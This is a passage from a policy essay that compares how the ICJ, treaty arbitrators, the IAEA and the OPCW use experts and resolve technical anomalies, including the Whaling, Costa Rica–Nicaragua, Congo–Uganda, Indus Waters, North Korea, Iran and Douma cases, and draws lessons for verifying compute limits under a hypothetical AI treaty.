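Al-Khasawneh and Simma also objected to the court privately consulting experts, known in French as *experts fantômes*, or ghost experts. A former president of the court, Robert Jennings, had written that it often employed mapmakers, hydrographers and other specialists without telling the parties. Parties cannot correct mistakes in advice they have not heard. Yusuf (2018), in *Le recours à des experts désignés par la Cour*, a speech he gave as the court's president, replied that these specialists are temporary staff who write no reports and only help judges with information. Devaney (2021), in *Reappraising the Role of Experts in Recent Cases*, finds this unconvincing, because explaining difficult science to judges is what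 an expert does.

### Cross-examining each side's experts

The court did better in *Whaling in the Antarctic*. The whaling convention allows whaling "for purposes of scientific research", and Australia argued that Japan's programme did not qualify. Australia called two experts and Japan called one, the Norwegian professor Lars Walløe. All three submitted written opinions. At the hearings in 2013, the side that called an expert could question him for up to half an hour, and the other side then had an hour. Several judges asked questions too.

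Walløe described himself as independent, but Australia's counsel revealed that he had received a high Japanese honour and had worked with Japanese scientists on parts of the programme's design. Walløe replied that he was at least more independent than one of Australia's experts, who was chief scientist of the Australian Antarctic Program. That was probably a good point, though Devaney thinks the exchange left doubts about Walløe's reliability.

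Japan's own expert told the court that Japanese scientists had not always explained clearly how they set the number of whales to kill. The judges cited this in 2014 when they ruled against Japan. An admission from a party's own expert is particularly strong evidence, and a neutral expert could not have supplied it.

Party experts also know the case materials. Devaney thinks governments could hardly have prepared cases as complicated as *Whaling* without specialists. In an AI dispute, engineers who had run B's data centre could explain its logs far faster than a professor who had never seen them.

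The drawback of letting the parties appoint experts is that a government will not knowingly call someone who might damage its case. Lawyers often help experts write their reports, and nobody has to disclose their communications. Devaney proposes that the ICJ separate consulting experts, who help a government build its case, from independent experts, who testify and had no part in drafting its arguments. Some national courts already make this distinction. It would be harder to maintain in an AI dispute, because the people who best understand a secret training run are likely to be the ones who carried it out.

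Cross-examination also depends on what the lawyers choose to do. In a dispute over a road beside a river, Costa Rica declined to question one of Nicaragua's experts, and Nicaragua presented this as an admission that his evidence was beyond challenge. A party cannot call the other side's experts. The court partly addressed this problem by telling both governments in advance which experts it would like to hear.

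### Experts chosen by the court

Yusuf argues for tribunal-appointed experts on the grounds that cross-examination helps judges understand why two specialists disagree but may not show them which one is right. By October 2018 the International Court of Justice had appointed its own experts only four times, twice in the *Corfu Channel* case of the 1940s. The most recent of the four was in a border dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua.

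The land border there ended near the mouth of a river, on a coast that erosion kept changing. In 2016 the court appointed two professors of geography, Eric Fouache and Francisco Gutiérrez, to answer four questions:

- What are the coordinates of the point where the river's right bank meets the sea at low water?
- What are those of the land point closest to one that an arbitrator had fixed in 1897?
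- Is there a sandbank or other feature between them, and does it stay above water at high tide?
- How likely is the area to change?

None of these questions was about who owns the beach. The experts visited in December 2016 and March 2017 to see the coast in both the wet and the dry season. Their 92-page report records failures as well as findings. For example, they used iron rods to search for an old marker but could not push them more than 50 centimetres into the sand. The ICJ's list of documents in *Maritime Delimitation in the Caribbean Sea and the Pacific Ocean* shows that Costa Rica commented in writing and the experts replied a week later. Both governments could have questioned the experts at the hearing, but neither thought it necessary.

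The court followed the experts almost completely. Nicaragua claimed that the border ran along a channel between the river and a lagoon. The experts found that the channel no longer existed, so the judges concluded in the ICJ's *Maritime Delimitation and Land Boundary* (2018) that no border could run along it. The experts also found that the edge of the lagoon was east of a Nicaraguan military camp, which put the camp on a beach that the judges had decided was Costa Rican. Nicaragua had therefore violated Costa Rica's sovereignty and had to remove the camp. Because the experts had called the coast very unstable, the court started the maritime border from a fixed point two nautical miles offshore and joined it to the shore with a line that moves with the coast.

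This was a nearly ideal case for court-appointed experts, because anyone could check the facts by visiting the site, and both governments cooperated. The court has no power to force a state to admit its experts. It had asked the two governments for maps, a speedboat, surveyors and people with shovels, and they could have refused. An AI treaty would therefore have to oblige its parties to give experts access to chips and logs.

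The reparations case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda was much harder. The ICJ had ruled in 2005 that Uganda owed Congo compensation for its part in a war that lasted from 1998 to 2003, but the two governments could not agree on an amount. In September 2020 the court decided to appoint four experts. According to the ICJ's *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2020), it asked them how many civilians had died because of the conflict, what resources Ugandan forces had plundered and what those resources were worth, and how much property the forces had destroyed.

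Uganda strongly objected, arguing that Congo had to prove its own claims and had not done so, and that the experts would be doing Congo's work for it. The court replied that its decision did not prejudge the amount, and that both sides could comment on the report and question the experts. But Uganda's complaint had some merit, because the experts could use public documents as well as the case file, so they might strengthen a claim that Congo had presented badly.

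Some of the questions also mixed fact with law. The court asked what quantity of gold, diamonds and timber had been "unlawfully exploited". It is much safer for an expert to estimate the quantity than to judge whether the exploitation was unlawful.

The judges followed some experts more closely than others. Debarati Guha-Sapir, a professor of public health, estimated that the conflict had caused nearly five million deaths, most of them from indirect causes such as disease. Henrik Urdal, a peace researcher, used records of violent deaths and estimated far fewer. The two were largely answering different questions. The judges found neither figure sufficient for deciding how many deaths Uganda had to pay for, and settled on a range of 10,000 to 15,000. For natural resources they awarded $60 million, close to the estimate of about $59 million from their expert, Michael Nest.

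According to the headnote of the ICJ's *Armed Activities* judgment (2022), the evidence was often insufficient to set a precise amount of compensation. Congo had asked for more than $11 billion. The Court awarded $325 million, payable in five yearly instalments (Ventura, *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*).

A court-appointed expert comes closest to deciding the case when the evidence is good and the question is narrow. One judge in the border dispute, Kirill Gevorgian, observed that the judgment relied heavily on two of the experts' factual findings. If those findings had been wrong, Nicaragua would have had to persuade the judges to doubt experts they had chosen themselves.

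### Making the experts talk to each other

National courts and commercial arbitrators have found ways to keep party-appointed experts while reducing their disagreements. One is the joint statement, for which the judge tells the experts to meet, usually without lawyers, and write down what they agree on, what they dispute and why. In England, the experts' agreement does not bind the parties unless the parties accept it.

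Suppose A's and B's engineers agree that there were 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. They can then calculate the average utilisation at which the run reaches 10²⁵ FLOP:

- If 30 days count: 10²⁵ / (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2.59 million seconds) ≈ 38.6%
- If 40 days count: 10²⁵ / (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 3.46 million seconds) ≈ 28.9%

A still thinks the average was 40%, and B thinks it was 30%. But the engineers do not need an exact figure if they can agree that the average was between 30% and 38% in both periods. For any average in that range, the run is under the limit if 30 days count and over it if 40 do, so the judges have to decide only whether the last ten days were training.

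If the engineers cannot agree, the tribunal can hear them together in concurrent testimony, or "hot-tubbing", where they answer the same questions and challenge each other's answers. Australian courts did much to develop the practice. It works well when a dispute depends on one technical assumption, because an expert is quicker than a lawyer to notice a weak answer. But the more confident speaker may win, and government engineers may not feel free to concede anything in front of their own country's officials.

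A tribunal can also have experts sit with the judges. Article 289 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows a court to select at least two scientific or technical experts to do this "but without the right to vote". The ICJ can appoint similar assessors. They can stop a judge from misreading a graph during private deliberations, when no witness is present. *The Use of Experts in WTO Dispute Settlement* (Pauwelyn, 2002) notes that such experts are largely beyond the parties' control. Unlike with ghost experts, the parties know who the assessors are, but they may not hear the advice. Neither the ICJ nor the law of the sea tribunal is known to have used assessors.

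Governments can also agree on a single expert. In the *Gulf of Maine* case, Canada and the United States jointly nominated a naval officer, Peter Beazley, to help the court describe their maritime border and draw it on charts. And a tribunal can decide the law first and leave the numbers for later. In the *Iron Rhine* arbitration of 2005, over the reopening of an old railway, the arbitrators recommended that Belgium and the Netherlands set up a committee of independent experts to work out the costs. If an AI tribunal ruled first on B's ten days, the parties might have no important disagreements left.

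### Experts with the last word

All these experts advise someone else, but governments sometimes agree to be bound by an expert's decision. Costa Rica and Nicaragua did so in 1896, when they had the US president appoint an engineer to settle any difference that arose while they marked their border. The engineer, General Edward Porter Alexander, gave five awards, and his rulings were final. His first award ended the argument in 1897 by running part of the border along a river channel. About 120 years later, the court's experts could no longer find that channel because the coast had moved and the sea had covered it.

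The best-known modern version is in the Indus Waters Treaty. In 2005 Pakistan objected to the Baglihar dam, which India was building on the Chenab river in Indian-administered Kashmir. Pakistan feared that gates low in the dam would let India control the flow. The World Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss engineer, as neutral expert. In 2007 he accepted the gates, because modern engineers use them to clear sediment, but he told India to lower the dam's height by 1.5 metres, reduce its operating storage by about 13% and raise the intakes for its turbines by 3 metres. Both governments accepted the decision.

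In his Baglihar decision, Lafitte had in effect interpreted a 1960 treaty in light of later engineering. In a 2013 case over another Indian dam, Kishenganga, a court of arbitration ruled that India could not lower the water below a certain level to flush out sediment, except in an unforeseen emergency. The court left Lafitte's decision in place, but only for Baglihar. Pakistan therefore had good reason to prefer arbitrators the next time, and India an engineer.

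In the dispute over the design of Kishenganga and a newer project, Ratle, Pakistan first asked for a neutral expert, then changed its mind and asked for arbitrators, while India asked for the expert. After years of delay, the World Bank started both procedures in October 2022, although it had warned that they might produce contradictory results. India refused to take part in the arbitration, which it considers illegal, but appeared before the neutral expert, Michel Lino. In January 2025, Lino ruled that he was competent to decide all the disputed points, and India welcomed the ruling.

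Three months later India suspended its participation in the whole treaty, after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, an attack it blamed on Pakistan. It then asked Lino to stop, but he continued without India and held a session in Vienna in November 2025. The arbitrators also continued, and India rejected their rulings. An expert's decision can be final under a treaty and still have little effect if one side no longer recognises the treaty's procedures. Drafters of an AI treaty could at least avoid the quarrel over which procedure to use by listing the questions that go to the expert and requiring any others to wait.

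Annex VIII of the Law of the Sea Convention provides for special tribunals of experts in disputes over fisheries, the marine environment, marine research and navigation. The parties can agree to have such a tribunal establish only the facts, leaving them free to argue about the law. Its findings are then conclusive between them unless they agree otherwise. This looks almost ideal for settling a FLOP count, but no government is known to have used it. Both sides have to consent, and once a dispute has begun, the side with the weaker facts has little reason to do so, so an AI treaty would need to secure that consent in advance.

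### A contested model of the North Sea

Governments sometimes disagree about a prediction rather than something experts can measure, such as a beach or a dam. The EU and the United Kingdom had such a dispute over sandeels, small fish that puffins and other seabirds eat. In March 2024 the UK closed its North Sea waters off England, and all Scottish waters, to sandeel fishing. British government scientists had used a computer model of the ecosystem to predict that a full closure would increase seabird numbers by about 7% in around ten years. The EU, whose boats lost the catch, argued that the model was not good enough to justify the ban.

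The trade agreement between the UK and the EU requires measures such as fishing closures to rest on the "best available scientific advice". In April 2025 three arbitrators ruled that the British advice met this standard, without having to decide whether seabirds would increase by 7%. The UK lost on a different point, because when it closed the English waters it had not properly weighed the damage to fishing rights the EU still held during a transitional period. A better model would not have helped, because the fault was in how ministers had balanced the interests.

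### Which method suits which AI question?

An AI treaty should probably have a neutral expert, with binding powers and a right of access, determine the number of chips, the dates of a run and the operations performed. These are facts about the past, so unlike General Alexander's channel, they will not change. The expert should still let the judges decide whether B exceeded the limit. If B refuses to appear, a tribunal-appointed expert is even more important, because B will not be there to test A's evidence.

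Disputes over method, such as how to estimate utilisation from power readings, are better suited to experts appointed by the parties, who write a joint statement and then testify together. Each government will have engineers who know more about its own chips than any outsider. The tribunal could keep a neutral expert in reserve for any points the parties' experts fail to resolve.

Capability tests need experts appointed by the tribunal and by the parties. A neutral laboratory should run the disputed test, but each side's specialists should be able to question its staff about token budgets, prompts and cheating. The laboratory's conclusion should not be binding where the threshold is as vague as "serious help" with a weapon, because the laboratory would then be interpreting the treaty, much as Lafitte did.

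If the treaty only requires a state to assess a model's risks on the best available evidence before releasing it, a tribunal can review the assessment as the sandeel arbitrators did, with assessors to help it understand the modelling. The meaning of "training run" is a question for the judges. In the whaling case, the experts on both sides agreed that killing whales can be part of research, but the court still had to decide for itself what the convention meant by "scientific research".

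## How does the IAEA resolve an anomaly before accusing a state?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) starts work much earlier than courts and arbitrators, who consult experts after one government has accused another. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material and let the IAEA check it, a system called safeguards. The Agency's Secretariat does the checking and often finds errors, most of which have innocent causes. If a serious one remains unexplained, the Director General reports it to the 35-government Board of Governors, which decides whether the state has broken its safeguards agreement.

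### What counts as an anomaly?

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), which has no legal force, distinguishes several kinds of problem. One is a discrepancy, an inconsistency within a plant's records or between those records and the state's reports or the inspectors' observations. For example, a plant's records might list 40 drums of uranium when inspectors count 39.

An anomaly is an unusual condition that might result from the diversion of nuclear material or that limits the IAEA's ability to reach a conclusion about the state. Examples include a large unexplained loss of nuclear material, tampering with the IAEA's seals or cameras, and refusing inspectors access to a place they have a right to see. An anomaly is not necessarily evidence of diversion.

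The terms "question" and "inconsistency" come from the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement under which a state declares more about its nuclear work and gives inspectors wider access. A question is about whether the state's declaration is correct and complete. An inconsistency is a conflict between the declaration and other information the Agency has. Either can become an anomaly if follow-up fails to resolve it.

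### How measurement error sets the alarm level

Suppose a plant separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. It started the year with 50 kilograms of plutonium, took in 800 and shipped out 790, so it should have 60 left. The operators measure their stock and find only 48. The difference is "material unaccounted for" (MUF):

MUF = (beginning stock + increases − decreases) − ending stock

MUF = (50 + 800 − 790) − 48 = 12 kilograms

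This is more than enough for a bomb, which needs about 7 to 10 kilograms according to Dawn's *South Korea made near bomb-grade uranium*. But the plant may not have lost anything. If a plant handles only sealed fuel rods, inspectors can count them and the MUF should be zero. If it processes powders and liquids, its accounts almost never balance exactly, because every measurement has some error. For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA expects a standard deviation of about 1%, which is 8 kilograms for every 800 kilograms of plutonium.

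Inspectors typically treat a MUF as significant if it is more than two or three standard deviations from zero, so the alarm level here would be 16 or 24 kilograms. A MUF of 12 would not set off either alarm. Assuming normally distributed errors, the two levels perform as follows:

| Alarm level | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of an alarm if 8 kg is missing | Chance of an alarm if 24 kg is missing |
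|---|---|---|---|
| 16 kg | 4.6% | 16% | 84% |
| 24 kg | 0.3% | 2% | 50% |

The lower level catches more thefts but casts suspicion on more innocent plants. Neither level is likely to detect the loss of a single bomb's worth of plutonium. Large plants therefore also need seals, cameras and more frequent measurements.

A state that knows the alarm level can divert small amounts of nuclear material that look like measurement error. It can also take more and falsify the records, which inspectors will notice only if they measure the right containers themselves. A developer could hide a training run in the same two ways when inspectors compare its chip capacity with its declared workloads.

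### From a question to a finding

Now suppose the MUF was 30 kilograms. Inspectors would treat this as a possible anomaly, recheck the records and remeasure some of the containers. The IAEA must send the state a statement of the inspection results, usually within 60 days, listing any discrepancies and whether they have been resolved. The state can then explain, for example, that a scale was wrong and 20 of the 30 kilograms never existed.

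Inspectors can also take environmental samples, for instance by wiping surfaces to collect particles too small to see. A laboratory measures the particles' isotopes (forms of an element with different atomic weights), which helps show how the material was produced or processed. Samples can reveal undeclared work, which a material balance does not cover.

If questions remain, the Agency can ask for more access. Under the Additional Protocol, it normally has to give 24 hours' notice, and the state can ask for managed access, which lets it protect sensitive items as long as inspectors can still answer their question. The Agency can also request a special inspection if the state's information and explanations are inadequate. A state that disagrees can use the dispute settlement procedure in its safeguards agreement, but the Board can demand immediate action without waiting for the outcome if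 it considers the action "essential and urgent".

The Board can find that the state is in non-compliance, which it must report to the UN Security Council under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute. It can also find that the Agency is "not able to verify" that the state has kept all its nuclear material out of weapons. This second finding doesn't require proof of diversion, so it puts pressure on the state to show its innocence.

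The Secretariat sometimes draws the legal conclusion itself, although only the Board's finding has formal consequences. Article XII.C requires inspectors to report "any non-compliance", and in 1993 the Director General told the Board that North Korea was in non-compliance with several articles of its agreement.

### North Korea: samples that contradicted the declaration

In its first declaration, submitted in May 1992, North Korea said it had separated plutonium at its new reprocessing plant only once, in 1990. By July, inspectors' samples had begun to contradict this. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium matched neither the declared history of the fuel it supposedly came from nor the waste supposedly left over.

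Director General Hans Blix told the Security Council that North Korea's plutonium and waste were like "two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993), meaning there had to be more of both somewhere. The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, but they could not show whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

The Agency asked for records, took more samples and held talks. In September 1992 two of its officials visited two undeclared sites. One had nothing to do with nuclear work, and the Agency lost interest in it. The other looked like a one-storey military store, but satellite pictures taken during construction showed a lower floor that was probably for nuclear waste. Other pictures showed a likely waste site nearby, covered with earth and planted with trees. The United States supplied the pictures, according to a history on a United Nations website.

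In February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection of the building and the buried site, the Agency's first such request for an undeclared location. North Korea refused, arguing that the sites were military and that the Agency had used information from a third party. The Agency replied that its doubts had started with its own samples, and that it could not ignore information about where the missing waste might be. This was a good answer, because the pictures showed inspectors where to look but the case did not depend on them.

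North Korea announced in March that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board made both findings. The non-compliance finding concerned North Korea's refusal to give access, so the Board did not have to decide whether North Korea had hidden plutonium, which nobody could have proved without entering the sites.

The process took about nine months from the first inconsistencies. It produced a careful technical record but did not get inspectors into the two sites. At the end of 2002, the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) reported that North Korea had disabled the Agency's monitoring equipment.

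### South Korea: breaches without a finding of non-compliance

In November 1997 the IAEA found two particles of slightly irradiated uranium with plutonium in samples from a research reactor site in Seoul, where South Korea had declared no work that could explain them. The detection technique was fairly new, so the Agency was cautious and did not ask South Korea about the particles until December 1999. South Korea admitted nothing. More samples confirmed the result in 2003, and the Agency asked again. In March 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had separated plutonium in 1982.

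South Korea had twice refused IAEA requests to visit a laser laboratory as a voluntary "transparency" measure. In August 2004 South Korea disclosed that scientists there had secretly enriched uranium in 2000. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) puts the average enrichment at about 10% and the highest at 77%. The amounts were tiny, at 200 milligrams of enriched uranium and 0.7 grams of plutonium, and the scientists had probably never separated most of the plutonium. South Korea said its government had not known about or authorised the experiments.

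The Director General listed South Korea's failures to report this work and called them "a matter of serious concern". He also reported that South Korea was now cooperating and that there was no sign the experiments had continued. According to the IAEA (2004), the Board agreed with his assessment on 26 November 2004. It did not find South Korea in non-compliance or refer it to the Security Council.

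Critics saw a double standard. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) points out that the Agency also reported on Iran that month. South Korea had used 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium metal in its secret enrichment experiments, and Iran had used 8 kilograms in similar ones. Yet the IAEA kept investigating Iran and let South Korea off.

The Board had a sensible reason to be lenient, since a state that expects punishment for a late confession may never confess. But Article XII.C has no exception for small quantities or late cooperation, and South Korea had denied the plutonium work for years before admitting it after a second set of samples. Without a published rule on when a correction closes a case, the Board could not easily show that it would have treated a less friendly state the same way.

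### Iran: six years of questions

The IAEA investigated Iran's secret nuclear work from 2002 to 2015, then paused while an international nuclear deal was in effect, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025). In 2018 and 2019 the Agency reviewed its information and began asking about possible undeclared material. It found particles of processed uranium at several undeclared sites. Iran maintained it had declared everything. The Agency's Board passed five resolutions between 2020 and 2024 calling on Iran to cooperate.

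In May 2025 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The three sites had been part of a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had kept material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018 and then moved it. Grossi could not say whether the sites' nuclear material had been used up, mixed with declared material or hidden. Some uranium from secret experiments in the 1990s was also still missing from the material balance, where it counted as material unaccounted for (MUF).

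The Board's resolution of 12 June 2025, in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), notes Grossi's conclusions and then states the Board's own findings. The Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate since 2019 was non-compliance, and that the Agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. It put off deciding when to report this to the Security Council. The United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted the resolution. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reports that 19 members voted for it, 11 abstained, and China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against.

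Iran's government argued in an *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* that there was no evidence it had diverted anything to military purposes, but the Board had not accused it of diversion. Iranian officials also said, in IRNA's *Tehran* (2025), that the report relied on information that Israel had fabricated. This is a fair worry about intelligence in general, since a hostile state may pass on false documents, but it is a much less convincing explanation for uranium particles. The objection has more force against the conclusion that the three places belonged to one organised programme, which the particles alone probably could not show.

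Later in June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, partly because the Agency had not condemned the attacks (Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026)). The two sides later agreed on how to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement after the Board passed another resolution that November (Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025)). Nuclear sites were hit again in a war that began in February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

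In June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, that Iran had still not remedied its non-compliance. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) shows that, a year after the original finding, the Board had not yet decided when to report to the Security Council or what the report would contain.

In November Iran told the Agency that it could not discuss inspections while the US president was threatening further attacks (Liechtenstein, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power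 plant in the previous quarter, and that nobody outside Iran could account for its highly enriched uranium. Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

Iran is right that the bombing interrupted inspections and gave it a reason to keep the locations of its uranium secret, but by then it had already failed for years to explain the particles.

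### What could an AI secretariat copy?

In all three cases, cooperation at the time of the Board's decision seems to have mattered more than the original offence. South Korea had enriched uranium in secret but avoided a finding of non-compliance because it opened its laboratories. The Board found North Korea and Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate. An AI treaty could likewise make withholding records from inspectors a breach. If B refused to hand over its logs, the treaty's governing board could act on the refusal without knowing how many operations B's chips had performed.

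The ten disputed days in B's data centre might never have led to an accusation under such a system. B declares a run of 30 days, but the secretariat's power readings show 40 days of heavy use. The secretariat records a discrepancy and asks B to explain it. B describes the practice stage and provides the logs from that stage. The secretariat checks them and reports how many operations the chips performed in each period, without deciding whether the last ten days count as training.

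The secretariat should set its alarm levels before any dispute, based on measured errors and a stated rate of false alarms. If it chose them after A complained, B could reasonably suspect it had picked a level to suit A. The secretariat should also accept tips from governments, since it would otherwise miss many undeclared sites, but it should treat them as reasons to investigate and base its findings on evidence it has collected or checked itself.

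An AI secretariat would need to work faster than the IAEA. The IAEA found traces of South Korea's plutonium experiment 15 years after it took place, but B could delete its logs in an afternoon. An AI treaty should therefore set short deadlines for answers and require a state to preserve all relevant records as soon as the secretariat asks a question.

The treaty's drafters should be most careful about copying the Board. Governments have to decide how to respond to a breach, but allies will tend to vote together, so a tribunal should first settle any dispute about what the treaty means. The drafters could also specify in advance when a state can correct its declaration without being found in breach, for example if the excess was small, the state reported it before anyone asked (which South Korea did not), and inspectors have seen all the records.

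## Why do laboratory findings on chemical attacks stay disputed?

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the ban on chemical weapons, much as the IAEA checks nuclear material. It also investigates attacks, and its rules for laboratory work are stricter than any that WTO panels or the ICJ have. Even so, people argued for years about an attack on the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018, in which 43 people died. They argued about what the chemicals found by the laboratories proved, how two gas cylinders had reached the buildings, and whether the OPCW had the authority to name the attacker, but few disputed which chemicals had been found.

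### From a sample to a result

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state's representatives normally take samples while the inspectors watch. The state may split each sample, by keeping part of it or taking a duplicate, so it can run its own test if it distrusts the OPCW's result. The inspectors seal their portion and keep a record, called the chain of custody, of everyone who handles it. If the sample leaves the site for analysis, at least two approved laboratories must test it, and the inspection report must describe their equipment and methods.

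The OPCW's own laboratory usually also sends them blanks, which contain no chemicals of interest, and controls, to which it has added a known chemical. The laboratories do not know which samples are which, so the OPCW is likely to notice if one of them contaminates its samples or misses a chemical.

Laboratories on the list, called designated laboratories, must keep passing proficiency tests, in which the OPCW sends them samples whose contents only the organisers know. A scientist at the British laboratory, quoted in Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*, said her team had 15 days to report results after opening the samples. A laboratory must normally take a test every year, and its last three grades must be three As, or two As and a B. One that falls short may have its designation suspended or withdrawn, and it receives no more real samples in the meantime.

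The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries as of March 2026. The OPCW had suspended four of them. Judging by the grades, these were the laboratories in Japan, Poland and Romania and one of India's two. Laboratories need a separate designation to analyse blood and urine.

Russia, China and the United States each have two laboratories on the OPCW's list of 29 designated laboratories, and Iran has one, so no bloc can say that only its rivals are qualified. But twelve of the 29 are in Europe, not counting those in Russia and Türkiye, while South America has one and Africa none. Most are military or defence institutes. The OPCW keeps secret which laboratories work on which case, according to its page on *Designated Laboratories*. This probably protects them from pressure, but a government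 that suspects bias cannot check who did the work.

Using two laboratories makes a false finding from laboratory error much less likely. If each had a 2% chance of wrongly reporting a chemical, and their errors were independent, both would make that mistake once in 2,500 cases (0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004). But if someone had tampered with the building before the inspectors arrived, both laboratories would report the same misleading result.

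### Was a chemical used, and who used it?

Three bodies have investigated chemical attacks in Syria:

- The Fact-Finding Mission, which the OPCW set up in 2014, determines whether someone used a chemical as a weapon. It has no mandate to determine who.
- The Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, identified attackers from 2015 until late 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council.
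- The Investigation and Identification Team has done this work inside the OPCW since June 2019. Member states voted to create such a body in June 2018, over Russia's objections.

For Douma, both the Fact-Finding Mission and the identification team used the standard of "reasonable grounds", which the identification team's report, OPCW (2023), describes as a sufficient and reliable body of information. The team stressed that it establishes facts and cannot find that a state has broken the Convention. In practice, its findings leave governments less to decide than findings about compute would. Someone would still have to interpret the treaty after experts established that B's chips performed 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, whereas a country whose air force dropped chlorine on an apartment building has broken the Convention on any reading.

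### Two inspectors against their own organisation

At the time of the attack, Syrian government forces were besieging Douma, the last rebel-held town in the area. Rescuers found many bodies in one apartment building with a yellow gas cylinder on its roof. A second cylinder lay in a bedroom of another building. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed Syrian sites on 14 April. OPCW inspectors did not reach the first building until a week later, so the three governments' credibility already depended on their accusation being right before anyone had taken an official sample.

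The Fact-Finding Mission collected 64 samples from the two buildings. In its final report in March 2019, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. It concluded that the chemical was probably chlorine gas and that the two cylinders were a "possible" source. Syria and Russia maintained that rebels and rescue workers had staged the scene.

In May 2019 someone leaked an engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who had examined the cylinders in Douma. He compared the damage to the cylinders and the buildings with what a fall from an aircraft should have caused, and concluded that both cylinders were more probably placed by hand. The OPCW mission's report relied instead on outside engineers, who thought falling cylinders could explain the damage.

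Emails and drafts leaked later that year revealed objections from Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had helped draft the mission's interim report. In June 2018 he had complained that a rewritten draft misrepresented the evidence by treating chlorine gas from the cylinders as the likely cause. He argued that the laboratories had found only traces of chlorinated chemicals, which could have come from a source such as household bleach. An earlier draft had also noted that the victims' reported symptoms did not fit chlorine, and according to leaked minutes, toxicologists had said the same. The OPCW dropped the disputed wording before publishing the interim report in July 2018, but the report did not discuss this mismatch between the symptoms and chlorine.

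The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, appointed outside investigators, who reported in February 2020 that both men had broken confidentiality rules. They said Henderson had helped the mission but was not a member of it, and had written his assessment with incomplete information. Whelan had left the OPCW in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis. Arias stood by the final report. Henderson, however, said in a video statement to a UN meeting that he had belonged to the team and that the final report contradicted what the inspectors in Douma had believed.

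The inquiry may well have been right about the leaks, but it investigated the inspectors' conduct rather than their science. Breaking confidentiality rules does not make an engineer's analysis of a cylinder wrong.

### What chemistry could settle

The identification team took the technical objections more seriously and tested the bleach theory by looking at phenols, compounds found in concrete and wood. Both bleach and chlorine gas attach chlorine atoms to phenols, but each added atom makes it harder to add the next. Bleach can add three, producing trichlorophenol. According to the team's experts, only chlorine gas is reactive enough to add a fourth. A designated laboratory found tetrachlorophenol, which has four chlorine atoms, in concrete from the room directly under the roof cylinder.

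Tetrachlorophenol also occurs as an impurity in some pesticides, but the laboratory found no trace of their main ingredient. A control sample taken 20 metres from the building's entrance contained no reportable chlorinated phenols. The concrete gave the most telling chemical result but had one of the weaker chains of custody. An outsider had collected it the day after the attack, and the team had to reconstruct who had held it until a laboratory received it in July.

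The argument also rests on conifer wood that the Fact-Finding Mission itself collected from the basement. The wood contained both trichlorophenol and bornyl chloride, and the team's expert knew of no single chemical other than chlorine gas that would produce both.

One laboratory also exposed pieces of the wood samples to chlorine again to see how much more trichlorophenol would form. The amount rose about fivefold in some pieces and a hundredfold in others. The pieces with the smaller increase must already have reacted with a lot of chlorine. The most heavily exposed pieces came from floor level, where chlorine gas would collect because it is 2.5 times as heavy as air. The experiment also helps with Whelan's point about traces because it compares the trichlorophenol in each piece with the amount the same wood could have produced.

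All this is good evidence against bleach, but it does not show that a helicopter dropped the cylinders. Someone who carried a real chlorine cylinder onto the roof and opened it would have left much the same traces. To examine how the cylinders arrived, the team consulted two trajectory specialists who had never worked on the case, simulated almost 80,000 trajectories and had two institutions carry out drop trials. It combined the results with witness statements, images and records of helicopter flights.

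In January 2023 the team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. Its case is much stronger than the Fact-Finding Mission's, partly because several kinds of evidence agree. But the team never got access to the buildings and could not re-examine the cylinders. Syria had taken charge of them in 2018 and told the OPCW in July 2021 that they had been destroyed, so engineers can no longer settle the matter by measuring the dents again.

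### Objections that no laboratory could answer

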